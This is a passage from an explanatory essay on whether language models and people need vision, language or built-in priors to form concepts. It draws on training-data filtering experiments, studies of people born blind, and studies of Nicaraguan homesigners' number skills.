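*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes a filter meant to remove sentences that directly show what words such as "herself" refer to. The filter removed any sentence in which such a word followed at least two nouns or pronouns, as in "Mary's aunt saw herself". The researchers preferred to remove too many sentences rather than too few, and they checked a sample by hand. The filter still removed only 0.067 per cent of the sentences.

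Researchers can filter much larger collections of text, and *Under the Influence* (2026) reports filtering up to 5.6 billion tokens. It also describes an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text. Their models still learned to handle such phrases because the text contained related ones. In another experiment, models learned to use made-up words from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect evidence.

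Puzzles are harder to identify than reflexive pronouns. Text without grid puzzles still contains chess problems, knitting patterns and spreadsheets, and if the researcher removes these as well, the training data eventually stops being rich. A series of increasingly strict filters would be more informative than a single one. If scores collapse as soon as the ARC material is removed, they depended on familiarity with the test. A gradual decline would suggest that many kinds of experience contribute.

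Learning curves are necessary because a comparison at a single point can mislead. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* recommends reporting how performance changes during training, and notes that a network sometimes begins to generalise only after its training accuracy has stopped rising. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* compares a video model and a language model on a task that requires connecting two points on a grid. After 100 training examples, the video model drew an unbroken path 87 per cent of the time and the language model 20.5 per cent. After 3,000, the figures were 99 and 79.5 per cent. The early part of the curve matters most to anyone who, like Chollet, cares about learning from few examples.

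None of this tests the mastery claim, because a network might learn new concepts without relying on core knowledge. To test that claim, the researcher could disable a core ability and see whether abstraction suffers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a network answers 90 per cent of questions about hidden objects and learns 60 per cent of new concepts. Disabling the features that track hidden objects reduces the first score to 50 per cent, which is chance, and the second to 35 per cent. Disabling the same number of unrelated features reduces the score on new concepts only to 57 per cent. General damage would then explain 3 of the 25 points lost on new concepts, and the network would seem to need its ability to track hidden objects for most of the rest.

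That would show what one trained network relies on, but another network might learn to abstract in a different way. A stronger test would be to train a new network on video in which nothing goes out of sight, and confirm that it doesn't represent hidden objects. If it still learned new concepts as well as the first network, abstraction wouldn't require that part of core knowledge.

### What people born blind know about appearance

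Some people grow up without sight or without language, so researchers can study the effects of a deprivation that would be unethical to impose on a child. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, studies what people born blind know about how things look.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The correlation between the two groups' sorting was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour, where 1 means the groups sorted identically and 0 means no relation.

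Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, blind participants judged that bats have skin like other mammals but are shaped like birds. They agreed least on colour, which is harder to infer in this way. Knowing that polar bears are bears doesn't let you work out that they are white. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, they should have agreed best on colour, because the sighted participants described colours more consistently than shapes or textures.

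Blind people understand a good deal about colour. The US National Eye Institute (2021) describes a study by Bedny's group in which people born blind understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. In an earlier study, all of the sighted participants but only half of the blind ones said that bananas are yellow and polar bears are white. Blind people could therefore understand how colour works without knowing what colour a particular thing is.

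*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) compared blind and sighted people with a version of GPT-4 trained only on text. All three estimated how many colours various man-made objects were likely to have. Blind and sighted people both gave higher numbers for a fairy-tale book than for an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that fairy tales are for children and that colours attract a child's attention. Blind people's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a large sighted group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's average correlation with either the blind or the sighted group was about 0.5.

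Hauptman and colleagues think that blind people work out the answer from the maker's intentions. They leave open whether GPT-4 does the same or relies on its much larger memory for text. GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it can describe an axolotl as pink, whereas a person who has heard little about axolotls would have to guess the colour.

These studies count against the idea that a learner needs vision to form concepts of visible things. But they don't show that language is enough, because blind people also touch things, hear them and move among them. Blind and sighted people's concepts also differ in some ways. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that in the animal study, both groups judged elephants to be larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

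### Counting without a conventional language

Some deaf people in Nicaragua have grown up without a spoken or signed language. They can't hear the Spanish around them and have never met users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, so they communicate with gestures of their own, called homesign. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four adult homesigners. (Spelke and Carey were among the co-authors.)

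The homesigners had jobs and handled money, so they lived in a culture where exact numbers mattered, unlike the Pirahã or the Munduruku. The researchers also tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language. If both groups succeeded, neither deafness nor lack of schooling could explain the homesigners' difficulties.

When asked to show with their fingers how many things were on a card, the homesigners were always right for one, two or three. For larger sets they were usually close but exactly right only 44 per cent of the time, even with no time limit. In other tasks, where they had to make a set equal to one they had just seen or felt, they succeeded on 33 per cent of sets larger than three, compared with over 90 per cent for both comparison groups. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) connect these results with Carey's two core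 systems for number, one exact but limited to three and the other approximate.

But the homesigners did understand that a set has an exact size. The researchers put objects in a box and held up fingers to show how many there were. The homesigners almost always repeated the same number of fingers when the researchers only stirred the objects, and never did when the researchers removed one. They knew that the number had changed, and usually in which direction, but had no reliable way to work out the new number.

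This supports Carey's view that people need more than the core systems to represent large exact numbers. A list of counting words is the obvious candidate, but Spaepen and colleagues say that other features of language might be responsible, and that tallies or written numerals might also be enough. The study had only four participants and can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Later work complicates the division between small and large numbers. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who learned their first language late had difficulty even with small sets, which core knowledge should handle without language. This finding is hard to reconcile with the homesigners' perfect scores on sets of up to three.

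Language also seems to matter for understanding other minds. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that adult homesigners with no sign of social impairment did not grasp that someone can act on a mistaken belief, despite a lifetime of watching and dealing with other people. Their interactive experience, together with the core knowledge of agents they presumably had, was not enough to give them this important concept.

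### Why machines may differ

In the eight-group experiment, all these people would belong to the groups with built-in priors. A person born blind interprets language with a human brain, which evolution has shaped to deal with objects, places and other people. The evidence therefore shows that a learner with those advantages can do without vision, but a network that starts without them might not be able to. Xie and Alanwar compare a text-only language model to a person born blind, since both learn about appearance from words. But a blind person can still pick up a cup and feel it, whereas the model has no senses.

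Human deprivation is also harder to interpret than an experiment that removes one kind of experience, because it changes other things too. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally processes vision responds to language, which may give them extra capacity for language. People without a conventional language also miss much of what others could have taught them. Raising chicks with a single object allows far more control, but chicks, like humans, have evolved brains.

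Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, while a large language model trains on at least a thousand times as many. A machine might therefore memorise facts that a blind person has to infer, or learn from examples what evolution supplied to people. So results from people don't show whether machines will fail at the same tasks, or whether they can succeed without human priors.

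Researchers could test some of these differences with an agent that has built-in priors and interactive experience but no language, the closest machine equivalent of a homesigner. They could ask it to match sets of objects, then teach some copies a list of number words and give the others equal practice without the words. If only the copies that learned the words went from matching amounts roughly to matching them exactly, language would have added something that acting on the world had not. Repeating the test with agents that have no built-in priors would show whether the words help only a learner that already has some sense of number.
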